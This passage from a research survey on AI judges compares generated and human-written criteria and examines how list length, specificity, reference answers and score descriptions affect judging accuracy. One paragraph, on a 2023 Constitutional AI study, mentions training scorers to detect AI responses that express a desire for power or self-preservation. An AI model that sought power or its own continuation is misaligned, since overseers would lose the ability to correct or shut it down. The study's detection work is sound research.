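RRD's large gain on JudgeBench depended on which models wrote the sample answers. GPT-4o's accuracy was 73.3% with answers from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.4% with Gemini's alone, and 62.3% with its own alone. Much of the gain may therefore have come from showing GPT-4o a stronger model's solutions, which can reveal what a correct answer contains.

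*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested human criteria on 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators wrote criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept the ones the annotators agreed on. Most lists had only four to six items. Judges then compared the answers using no criteria, criteria they had written themselves, or the human criteria.

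Without criteria, accuracy was mostly between 40% and 50%, which is unsurprising for pairs chosen to mislead. Generating their own criteria helped systems reach about 58%. But Zhang and colleagues report a further gap of 27% between generated and human criteria, which extra computation did not close.

They attribute the gap mainly to unstated requirements. A request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the user mentions neither. Models can check such requirements when someone else writes them down, but often omit them when writing the criteria themselves. This can be consistent with Furuhashi and colleagues' finding that generated items often added unstated points, since a model may add several sensible points and still miss the one that decides between two answers.

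A list that works for one model may also not suit another. Chen and colleagues report that GER-Eval (Siro and colleagues, 2026) found model-written criteria to be consistent within a single model but much less so across models. A developer who generates a list with one model and applies it with another should therefore test that combination.

### Where generated lists help

Generated lists seem most useful when the request already contains the important requirements. Furuhashi and colleagues tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 885 pairs that mostly test whether an answer follows its instructions. Six were least accurate without a list. GPT-4o, one of the other two, was least accurate with lists that a model had revised using its own feedback.

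Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a list only when a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. On LLMBar, this made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and generation method. It made no statistically significant difference when judges scored single InFoBench answers from 1 to 5.

Generated lists can also help on questions with a right answer, despite the results on JudgeBench. In *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges*, Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy (2025) had a small Qwen model write criteria from both the instruction and the answers. Its accuracy in judging reasoning questions in 11 languages rose from 64% to 77%, close to GPT-4o's 79%. On conversations, it rose only from 72% to 75%. The figures for judges without a checklist came from an earlier paper.

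This judge chose which criteria to use and made the final decision itself, whereas Shen and colleagues' judge had to add up the verdicts. That freedom may have protected it from bad criteria. Seeing the answers first probably helped too, but a model that sees them may write criteria that suit whatever an answer happens to contain. Zhang and colleagues hid the answers from their annotators for this reason.

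Low signal is still a problem with newer methods. *Rubricon*, from October 2026, compares six ways of generating lists on the RubricBench pairs. The scores of the two answers differed by more than 0.10 in only 46% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the method. In the rest, the answer people preferred and the one they rejected received nearly the same score.

Skalnes and colleagues, also in October 2026, tested whether generated and expert lists respond to the same changes. They altered answers to pass or fail one list, then scored them with the other. Changes that made an answer worse on one list also lowered its score on the other, but improvements on one didn't reliably raise the score on the other. A developer may therefore be able to use a generated list to detect when a chatbot has got worse. The list is a less reliable guide to making the chatbot better, because meeting all its criteria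 may not improve an answer by an expert's standards.

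## Does a longer list lead to better criticism?

Each added criterion gives a critic another chance to find a real fault, but also another chance to complain about something that is fine. For a judge, extra criteria should average out mistakes, unless the judge makes the same mistake on many of them. Two simple models show how large these effects can be. Few experiments change only the number of criteria, and those that come closest give conflicting results on whether longer lists help.

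### More faults found, more false complaints

Suppose a piece of work violates a share p of the criteria on a list. The critic notices each violation with probability d, the detection rate, and wrongly complains about each criterion the work meets with probability f, the false-complaint rate. The share of its complaints that are correct will then be about:

Precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose an essay has six faults and a critic has d = 0.8 and f = 0.1. A list of 40 criteria covers all six faults, while a list of eight covers only two.

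| | 8 criteria | 40 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria the essay violates | 2 | 6 |
| Correct complaints, on average | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| False complaints, on average | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Precision | 73% | 59% |
| Share of the six faults found | 27% | 80% |

With the long list, the critic finds three times as many faults, but about two in five of its complaints are false. F1 rises from 0.39 to 0.68.

Precision falls because the essay violates the added criteria less often, not because the list is longer. The formula has no term for the number of criteria, and d and f are the same for both lists. The essay violates a quarter of the criteria on the short list but only an eighth of the added ones (four of 32). The added criteria therefore produce 3.2 correct complaints and 2.8 false ones. If the essay had violated a quarter of them too, precision would have stayed at 73%. In real lists, later criteria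 probably are violated less often, because people tend to write down the most common faults first.

Long lists are worst for good work. If an essay meets every criterion, every complaint about it is false. On such an essay, this critic would make an average of 0.8 false complaints with eight criteria and four with 40. If its errors were independent, it would make no complaints 43% of the time with the short list, but only 1.5% with the long one.

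These results depend heavily on f, which can be very low when the criteria are simple facts. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The model wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing items, so its detection rate was about 0.9, and it wrongly rejected only 0.1% of the items that were present. At those rates, the list of 40 would produce 5.4 correct complaints and almost no false ones, for a precision of 99%.

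Other criteria give much worse results. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, models looked for faults in software requirements. Every complaint that a requirement was unnecessary was wrong, and only about half of the complaints about ambiguity were right. Complaints about correctness were reliable, but the models rarely noticed those faults, so d was low as well as f. Ten extra criteria like Zhu's would therefore do a writer almost no harm, while ten about whether something is necessary could fill a critique with bad advice.

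The model also assumes that a critic checks each criterion equally well however many there are, which may not be true of a critic with limited time. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers. In one test, the researchers added checks on secondary claims to its checklist but kept the same time and token budget. The system found 1.3 percentage points more of the known issues, but a separate measure of coverage fell by 1.5 points, possibly because the new checks left less time for the old ones. A checklist with the same questions for every paper missed more issues than one chosen to suit the paper's claims, so choosing the right checks may matter more than adding to them. Coverage rose far more in LLMCrit, but its critics also got extra prompts.

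### More reliable scores, up to a ceiling

For scores, the usual argument for a longer list comes from educational testing. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences in quality and not error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the effect of lengthening a test, known as the Spearman–Brown formula. If one item has reliability r, the total of k similar items has reliability:

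R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

An item with a reliability of 0.3 is a poor measure by itself. Five such items have a combined reliability of 0.68 (1.5/2.2), and twenty have 0.90 (6/6.7). Another twenty would raise it only to 0.94, so most of the benefit comes from the first twenty.

The formula works because real quality affects all the verdicts in the same direction, while independent errors partly cancel. When a judge adds up k verdicts, the variance due to quality grows with k² and the variance due to error grows only with k. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the same argument about independent noise in the criteria when models are trained on rubric scores.

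But the errors are unlikely to be independent when one judge applies the whole list. If confident prose makes the judge generous on accuracy, it may also be generous on completeness and organization, an example of the halo effect. Suppose that 30% of the variation in each verdict comes from quality, 20% from an error shared by all the criteria, and 50% from independent errors. With k criteria, the reliability of the total is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5/k):

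| Criteria | All errors independent | Some error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

Adding criteria reduces only the independent part of the error, so reliability can never exceed 0.3/0.5, or 0.60. Someone who looked only at the verdicts could easily miss this limit, because the shared error raises the correlation between criteria from 0.3 to 0.5, and the Spearman–Brown formula would then give a reliability of 0.95 for twenty criteria.

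Zhu's results show a mild version of this. The judge's verdicts on the ten checklist items scored 0.52 on a standard measure of consistency. Zhu calculated that the score would have been about 0.47 if the judge had made errors at the same rates but independently. The judge's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, which made its verdicts look more consistent. The correct verdicts also scored 0.52, so the measure reflected how Zhu had built the answers more than the judge's performance. The judge's total scores correlated at 0.92 with the true totals.

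Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a similar ceiling on how reliable a benchmark can become by adding questions. A judge may consistently favour one AI system over another for reasons unrelated to quality, and asking more questions doesn't remove that preference. With one judge drawn from a group of six current models, the reliability of scores on MT-Bench questions could not exceed 0.798, however many questions were used. A second judge helps because it has different preferences. Under MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, two judges with 30 questions did as well as one judge with 77. When judges compared two answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986, so the problem seems to be worse for scores.

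Additional judges also share errors, though. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). By the same formula, twenty criteria with equally correlated errors would be worth about 2.4 independent ones.

Criteria often overlap in practice. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) used five criteria to score 210 attempts at consulting tasks. Scores on different criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60, which suggests that the criteria measured only two or three different things. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a single estimate of overall quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between verdicts on different criteria.

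These correlations don't prove that the judges made shared errors, because good work tends to meet many criteria at once. Overlapping criteria can also be useful in written criticism even when they add little to a score. For example, answers that omit the dose of acetaminophen in milligrams may tend to omit the daily maximum too, but a writer who omits both still needs to be told about both.

### Halving and lengthening a checklist

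Furuhashi and colleagues varied the length of checklists directly. GPT-4o wrote an ordinary checklist for each task, then one with half as many items and one with one and a half times as many. On LLMBar, the short, ordinary and long checklists averaged 2.3, 4.6 and 7.0 items. Three other methods kept roughly the ordinary length but changed how GPT-4o wrote the items: it considered possible correct answers, revised the list using its own feedback, or followed the prompt from TICK. Eight judges then used the six kinds of checklist to compare pairs of answers in LLMBar and to score single answers in InFoBench from 1 to 5.

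No list length was best for every judge and task. When comparing answers, Qwen2.5-32B did best with the half-length and longer lists, while Qwen2.5-7B did worst with the half-length list, worse even than with no list. When scoring single answers, the longer list was the best for Qwen2.5-32B and the worst for Mistral-Small-24B, while Gemma-2-9B did best with the half-length list. The paper reports the longer list as both the best and the worst for Gemma-2-27B, which must be a mistake. In 12 of the 16 combinations of judge and task, the best list was one of about the ordinary length that GPT-4o had written in a different way.

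This experiment covers only a narrow range of list lengths, so it provides little evidence about lists of 20 or 40 criteria. It also changed how specific the criteria were. For a question about productivity while working from home, one item on the ordinary list was whether the suggestions were clear and could be put into practice. The longer list had more specific items, such as guidance on setting goals or prioritizing tasks. A model that has to write more items may run out of general ones and turn to details.

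Furuhashi and colleagues' other idea was to use a checklist only for difficult cases. The judge first compared each pair ten times without a list, five times in each order. It used the list only if enough of the ten verdicts disagreed with the majority. The 20 significant differences, out of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, all came from half of the judges:

| Judge | Checklist methods with a significant difference |
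|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 of 6 |
| The other four | 0 of 6 each |

When ten verdicts agree, a list has little to fix and may introduce mistakes, so it makes sense to use one only when they disagree. Selective use showed no such benefit for single answers, which may be partly due to the human scores. The human raters also disagreed about those answers, with a correlation of only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones.

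To see which items did harm, the researchers took the checklists that had moved Qwen2.5-7B's scores away from human scores and removed items one at a time. About 40% of the items in these checklists lowered agreement with people (3,847 of 9,157 for LLMBar and 599 of 1,472 for InFoBench), most of them only slightly. Some of these small effects are probably noise, since removing an irrelevant item will often shift the average score a little up or down.

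The researchers also read 204 of the items that had most reduced agreement with human scores, and considered 87% of them reasonable. Most of the reasonable ones matched criteria that people had written. An item can therefore lower agreement and still be worth including in a critique. For example, someone rating an email may not care whether its subject line is suitable, so a judge that deducts a point for an unsuitable one will agree with that person less, but the writer may still want to fix it.

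### Adding criteria one by one

Another way to test length is to change how many criteria the judge uses while keeping their wording the same. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, did this for search engines. Their judge scored a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: how exactly it answers the query, whether it is on the same topic, how much of it deals with the query, and whether it gives useful context. Each criterion was scored in a separate call, and a final call combined the scores into one rating. Farzi and Dietz used these ratings to rank search systems, then compared the rankings with those based on human ratings.

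Farzi and Dietz tested sets of one, three and four criteria on three datasets, with two Llama models and two measures of rank correlation, for 12 comparisons. No smaller set was consistently better than all four criteria. They conclude that using all four is the most reliable choice, because it fell more than 0.025 below the best result in only two comparisons. But using the exactness criterion alone fell that far behind in only one. On one dataset, the smaller Llama model's ranking had a Kendall correlation (another measure of how similar two orderings are) of 0.87 with the human-based ranking when it used all four criteria, and 0.91 when it used only the context criterion.

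The single criteria may have done so well partly because the test was to rank search systems. Each system's position depends on ratings of many passages, so individual mistakes tend to cancel. With all four criteria, the smaller model gave the same rating as a person only 39% of the time on the main dataset, but its ranking of the systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the ranking based on human ratings. Four criteria could still be better than one for judging a single passage or explaining what is wrong with it. The tests with one criterion also omitted the final call, so they differed in more than the number of criteria.

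Two studies from 2026 varied the number over a wider range. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a small Qwen model used generated criteria to predict which of two images people preferred:

| Criteria generated per training pair | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% |
| 5 | 70.2% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 20 | 74.4% |

This is the best evidence that more criteria can improve verdicts, and accuracy was still rising at 20 criteria. But the numbers in the table are counts of the criteria the model generated before another step organized them, so the final list may have grown less than those counts did.

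*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) got a different result. A small model was trained to answer questions that require several searches, such as when a particular professor's university was founded. A second model wrote criteria for each search and scored the search against them, and the average score was the reward. The paper compared one, three, five, seven and nine criteria per search, with the same initial recorded searches and training method.

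The trained model did best with three criteria, answering 42.8% of questions exactly right. It did worse with five and seven, and only partly recovered with nine. The nine criteria covered only about three themes, and most of the extra ones repeated a point in different words, so asking for more criteria mostly gave extra weight to the same few ideas.

The drop of two or three percentage points could easily be chance, since the test had 500 questions. The experiment also measured how well the model learned to search, which is only indirect evidence of the scores' quality. Still, the repetition may explain why the two studies disagree. There are only a few useful things to say about one search, but an image can go wrong in many ways, so a longer list has more to cover.

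### When the number is not the only change

Other results often cited in favour of detailed lists come from experiments that changed several things at once. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a benchmark of 12,553 unanswered biomedical research questions. A model writes five to eight weighted criteria for each question, and every judge uses the same list. One question asks whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Its list requires an answer to name a particular mechanism and to acknowledge that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial. It also penalizes claims that one is proven to work.

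With these lists, the rank correlation between different model judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The earlier method had judges score answers on a few abstract dimensions. The new method changed the number of criteria, made them specific to the question, and replaced a continuous scale with three possible verdicts. Any of these changes could account for the increase. Jeong attributes it to fixing the list before judging begins, so that every judge checks the same things.

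There was also no comparison with human experts, and judges can agree more with each other without becoming more accurate, since a list can teach them all to look for the same wrong thing. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models score news summaries, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the parts of the scoring guide on which the models disagreed most. Krippendorff's alpha among the models rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change.

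Han and Kim also tested turning a scoring guide into a list of separate criteria, with no other intended change. Alpha among the judges fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556 on news summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench. These results give no sign that a list format by itself makes judges more consistent.

Pu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGE ANYTHING*, compared three ways of judging answers that involve text, images, video and audio. The judges used no criteria, six broad dimensions (such as relevance and clarity), or a checklist written for the individual task. The checklists had about 19 items each. Some tasks required a text answer about material in any of these forms, while others required an image, a video or a sound. The results for three of the five judges show how much the effect varied:

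| Judge and test | No criteria | Six dimensions | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text answers: correlation with human scores** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.456 | 0.565 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4o | 0.461 | 0.576 | 0.623 |
| **Text answers: correct choices between two** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 63.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1% | 47.8% | 53.9% |
| **Images, video and sound: correct choices between two** | | | |
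| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.7% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 32.3% | 30.3% |

Checklists improved all five judges' scoring of text answers, but didn't reliably improve their choices between two answers. With checklists, GPT-4o became much worse at choosing between images, videos and sounds. Pu and colleagues found that it described details that weren't in the answers. Judges also tended to declare a tie when a dimension hardly applied to the task, such as coherence for a sound effect, while people chose the answer they liked better overall.

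Individual items could help or mislead. In one case, a checklist led a judge to lower its score for creativity from 4 to 2, closer to the human score. In another, an item about harmful content led Gemini 1.5 Pro to treat a harmless picture of a gun as harmful in itself.

The gains from checklists can't be attributed to length, because the checklists were also more specific than the six dimensions and people had selected their items. Gemini 1.5 Pro had also drafted the checklists, which might help explain why it benefited the most.

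The strongest warning against complicated lists has a similar limitation. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on grading student essays and answers to instructions. More complex rubrics tended to lower the models' agreement with people. But complexity here included the number of criteria, how closely the descriptions of different score levels depended on one another, and how much ambiguity the judge had to resolve, so a long list of simple yes-or-no questions might be less complex than three overlapping scales.

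The way a judge combines its verdicts can also make a long list look worse. When comparing essays, Huynh and colleagues counted one as better only if it scored at least as well on every criterion and higher on at least one. They found that such cautious rules tended to lower agreement. These rules also become harder to satisfy as the list grows. If scores on different criteria were unrelated and never tied, one of two essays would beat the other on every criterion half the time with two criteria, but only 6% of the time with five.

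## How specific should each criterion be?

Several of the experiments on length also changed how specific the criteria were, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. Criteria can also be specific in different ways, and a kind of detail that helps on an exam question may do little for an essay.

### Three ways to add detail

Consider the criterion "Gives clear advice on when to see a doctor". The acetaminophen reply recommends a doctor if the symptoms last more than a few days, and two judges could easily disagree about whether that is clear. An author could tie the wording to the task, describe what earns each score, or supply the correct answer:

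| Added detail | New version | Result for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wording tied to the task | "Gives a number of days after which a person with a fever should see a doctor" | Fail |
| Descriptions of score levels | "1: No advice on seeing a doctor. 3: Advice to see a doctor, but no exact number of days. 5: A number of days, and the symptoms that need urgent care" | 3 |
| The correct answer | "See a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. Get urgent help for a stiff neck or confusion" | Partial match |

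With the task wording, the judge only has to look for a number, so a reply that recommended waiting 30 days would pass. The score descriptions allow partial credit and show the writer what would earn a higher score, but they don't include the right number either. The correct answer does include it, but the judge then has to decide how far a reply may differ from that answer.

Written feedback changes in the same way. A critic that has the correct answer, and not just the task wording, can ask for three days instead of just a number of days, but it may also complain about a reply that sensibly recommends two.

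Many criteria mix these kinds of detail. The criterion "States a maximum of 4,000 mg or less for 24 hours" is specific to the task and contains part of the correct answer.

### General axes, shared criteria and criteria for one question

Dhole's test on HealthBench questions, in which judges had to score a physician's answer above a bad one, is mainly about wording tied to the task. The judges had one of four levels of guidance:

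- no criteria, only a request for a single score
- five general axes, such as accuracy and completeness
- 37 more detailed criteria that many questions share
- the criteria that physicians wrote for the individual question

The question from the person in labour at a rural health post shows how much the levels differ. To apply the completeness axis, a judge has to know what a complete answer would contain. The physicians' criteria specify that the answer should name complications, such as a breech position or heavy bleeding, and tell the person to arrange transport with the staff. It loses points for unverified treatments, such as steam from boiled herbs.

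Judges did best with the physicians' criteria, while broader ones often led to ties. Even so, the 37 shared criteria were better than none.

The test favoured question-specific criteria, because a model had written the bad answers to fit the criteria for other questions. Such an answer could be accurate, clear and well organized, and so score well on general axes, but still miss most of what the physicians wanted. A harder test would use answers that stay on the subject but get one important thing wrong.

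RubricBench is a harder test because its pairs of answers were chosen to mislead judges, and human criteria for individual instructions improved verdicts there too. Question-specific criteria therefore seem to have a real advantage, though probably smaller than Dhole's test suggests.

The number of criteria also changed between levels, from five to 37 and then down to about ten for an average question. If the judge applied all 37 shared criteria to every question, the last step improved accuracy while shortening the list, which would suggest that specificity caused the improvement. If it applied only the relevant ones, the list may have grown at each step, and the test can't separate the effect of specificity from the effect of having more criteria.

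### What the correct answer adds

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, separated the correct answer from the rest of the rubric. The study used questions from national exams in Taiwan, where the examining boards often publish official answers as well as marking criteria. Six judges graded model-written answers to twelve questions, in subjects such as geography, chemistry and mathematics. The judges were a small GPT-5.6 model and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. They graded the same answers with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither:

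| What the judges saw | Agreement among judges (intraclass correlation) |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and score levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and score levels made no measurable difference to this agreement. The judges gave very slightly higher scores, and their scores for the same answer varied a little more. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. The judges also graded the official answers, which were not labelled as such, and in this last setup gave them an average of only 95.7%.

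A judge that has the official answer only needs to compare, while a judge without it has to solve the problem first. The results for individual questions support this explanation. Without any guidance, judges still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the differences between scores shrank by about two thirds. Reasoning effort also began to matter, and the scores of low-effort judges moved furthest from those they had given with the full rubric.

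When a question has a correct answer, a teacher with limited time should probably write it down before adding detail to the score levels. The same may be true for written critiques. Lan and colleagues found that removing the reference answer from their small critic model's preparation hurt its critiques more than removing the criteria did.

But Lin's result doesn't apply to open-ended work. Three of the twelve questions were essays for which the boards publish no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with nothing to mark against. The six writers' essay scores differed by no more than 4% of full marks in every condition, even on a scale of more than 20 levels. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, and Lin points out that only human markers could settle which. No humans marked any of the answers, so the study measures whether the judges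 agree, not whether they are right.

A low intraclass correlation can also be misleading. On six other questions, mostly essays without a published rubric, it was only 0.466, but the judges' scores for each answer were no further apart than on questions with detailed rubrics. The correlation was low because the judges gave nearly every answer the same mark, so scores varied little between answers.

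### Reference answers on open-ended tasks

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with people on BiGGen-Bench, which covers nine kinds of task, including reasoning and following instructions. Each task has its own criteria, with a description of every score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer worth 5. The researchers removed the criteria, the reference answer or both, and measured the correlation with human scores:

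| What the judge saw | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Here the criteria helped more than the reference answer, the opposite of Lin's result. This makes sense if the tasks have many good answers, because a judge can't learn from one example which differences matter. The weaker model, Llama, lost more without guidance. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from reasoning before scoring when it had both the criteria and the reference answer, but gained more when it had neither. Similarly, reasoning effort made a difference for Lin's judges only when they had no guidance.

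When GPT-4o scored the same answer five times, its scores agreed almost as well without guidance (alpha = 0.896) as with it (alpha = 0.908). However, the scores given without guidance correlated much less with people's scores.

### How much to say about each score

Yamauchi and colleagues also found that judges given descriptions of only scores 1 and 5 agreed with people at least as well as judges given descriptions of all five. Perhaps a model can infer the middle scores from descriptions of the best and worst answers. Someone writing criteria could then skip the descriptions of 2, 3 and 4, which are often the hardest to write.

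Longer descriptions also added little in essay scoring. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four models score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The models used the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word version of it, or only an instruction to give a score from 0 to 5. In the short version, an essay that earns a 5 has "clear organization, strong examples, smooth flow, and excellent language use".

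Yoshida measured agreement with experts using quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa in which an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. Kappa was less than 0.01 higher with the full rubric than with the short one for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, and not significantly different for GPT-4o mini. All three models did better with either rubric than with none. But Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse as the rubric became more detailed, because it gave higher scores. Kappa was about 0.6, well below the 0.8 to 0.9 that experts typically reach with one another.

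This test probably undervalues the full rubric. The dataset gives the experts' ratings only as low, medium or high, so Yoshida had to merge scores of 4 and 5, and scores of 0, 1 and 2. If the longer descriptions helped a model tell a 4 from a 5, the results wouldn't show it. The models may also have learned the official TOEFL standards in training, and would then need less explanation than for a school's own rubric. All four models are from 2024, so the comparison needs repeating with current ones.

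Another choice is how many levels to grade each criterion on. In Sharma and colleagues' tests on research reports, judges agreed with people much better on pass or fail (an F1 score, averaged over the possible verdicts, of 0.72 to 0.76) than on a scale that also allowed partial credit (0.53 to 0.57). The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good reports from bad ones. But a judge that guessed at random would also score about 0.17 higher with two equally common verdicts than with three, so most of the gap could come from having fewer verdicts to choose from.

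Partial credit may be useful to a writer even if judges apply it inconsistently. The comment "You advise seeing a doctor but give no number of days" is more helpful than "fail", whatever the score.

### Examples and clearer wording

An author can also explain a criterion by example. Huynh and colleagues gave language models judging student essays three sample essays with high, medium and low human scores, along with extra context. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose on every essay criterion, with Kendall's correlation for word choice going from 0.45 to 0.55. Llama 3.1 70B improved on some criteria and got worse on others, falling from 0.55 to 0.51 on word choice.

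The samples helped much less when judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response followed its instructions. GPT-4o's correlation rose only from 0.464 to 0.471, and Llama's fell slightly. One likely reason is that the sample essays answered the same prompt as the essay under review, while the sample responses were written for other instructions and judged on different questions. Examples should probably come from the same task.

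This part of the study is also the clearest evidence that specific criteria are not always better. Without samples, GPT-4o matched people more closely when it gave one overall score from 1 to 5 (0.536) than when it answered questions written for the individual instruction (0.464). The researchers suggest that people care about some requirements more than others, while the share of yes answers counts them all equally. However, people also used a different format in each case, and yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, which complicates the comparison.

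More detailed instructions do seem to make a judge steadier. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judges the same prompt in four versions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They analyzed the scores with a model from educational testing:

P(score of text j ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θⱼ − βₖ)))

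Here θⱼ is the underlying quality of the text, and βₖ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more. A higher α means that scores respond more sharply to quality. Each of the four versions of the prompt has its own α and βₖ, but a text's quality is the same in all of them, so the researchers can separate the effect of the wording from real differences between texts.

Choi and colleagues then calculated two figures. The first is how much quality varies among texts with the same score, and how much that variation changes between versions of the prompt. They treat a change of less than 0.10, relative to the average, as steady. The second is the reliability of the estimated quality.

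Detailed instructions usually improved steadiness but not reliability. When GPT-4o rated how engaging chat replies were, the change between versions fell from 0.52 to 0.16, while reliability went from 0.72 to 0.69. Naturalness was an exception for two models: GPT-4o's reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.83, and Llama 4 Scout became less steady. Using five score levels instead of three raised reliability more consistently than detailed instructions did, and seven levels added no clear further gain.

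A clearer criterion can also lead every judge to the wrong interpretation. In Han and Kim's experiment, a model rewrote the clauses that judges disagreed about and, separately as a control, an equal number of other clauses. On news summaries, only the first set of edits made judges agree much more with one another. Agreement with experts was slightly higher after the control edits (0.516, compared with 0.494), although that difference could be chance. The model could identify that a clause had two readings, but it had no information about which one the experts had used. Han and Kim recommend using disagreements to find unclear clauses and a few human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

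Negative wording is a particular risk. An answer meets one HealthBench criterion only if it doesn't ask the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded an answer that consisted only of follow-up questions. The model correctly explained that the answer failed, but marked the criterion as met.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale by reversing the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the answers the same. A small Qwen2.5 judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so for only 17% of answers from one model and 32% from another. Some of the reversed criteria may not have been exact opposites, since a small model wrote them. The judge was also weak in general. When the criterion stayed the same and the answer changed from good to bad, it reversed its verdict only 38% of the time. Better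 wording can't help much if the judge barely takes the criterion into account.

### One general principle or many specific ones

Constitutional AI used about ten principles. In 2023, when models were much weaker, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace more specific ones (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*).

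Researchers first wrote four principles for each of five undesirable traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. A model used these principles to choose the better of two responses, and its choices were used to train a second model to score responses. The researchers then repeated the process with general principles, such as choosing the response that poses less of a threat to humanity. In one comparison, they kept the questions and responses the same, so only the principles differed.

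The general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. They did worst on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the scoring model rated the harmless response higher nearly 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. The general principles were effective at detecting undesirable traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. That model also detected ordinary harmful responses better than one trained on human feedback, although nobody had written a principle about them.

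A general principle can therefore cover faults that its writers didn't think of, if the model understands what the principle implies. Models are far more capable now than in 2023, so general criteria may work better than they did then. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which discusses these experiments from a legal point of view, warns that a model interprets "good for humanity" through its training data. Its interpretation may favour the perspectives most common in that data, and people may not notice this before they deploy the model. Specific principles give developers more control over particular behaviour, and Kundu and colleagues conclude that both kinds are useful.

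Likewise, in a criteria list, a broad criterion such as "Contains no dangerous advice" could catch the phrase "completely safe" even if nobody thought to write a criterion about it. A specific criterion is more useful where the standard is hard to guess, as with the strength coach in Yen and colleagues' test.

### What a specific criterion can get wrong

An overly specific criterion can treat one expert's opinion as the standard. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion but didn't name Section 1023/1, the good-faith provision that decided the case. The first examiner gave minimal credit because of this omission, while the second thought the section was implicit in the reasoning. Three language models gave the answer 5.5 or 6.

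With the criterion "Names Section 1023/1", every judge would fail the answer on that point, so measured agreement would be high. But whoever wrote the criterion would have settled a real dispute between examiners in favour of the strictest one. The criterion "Names Section 1023/1 or explains the good-faith exception" would accept the second examiner's view, but the judge would have to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

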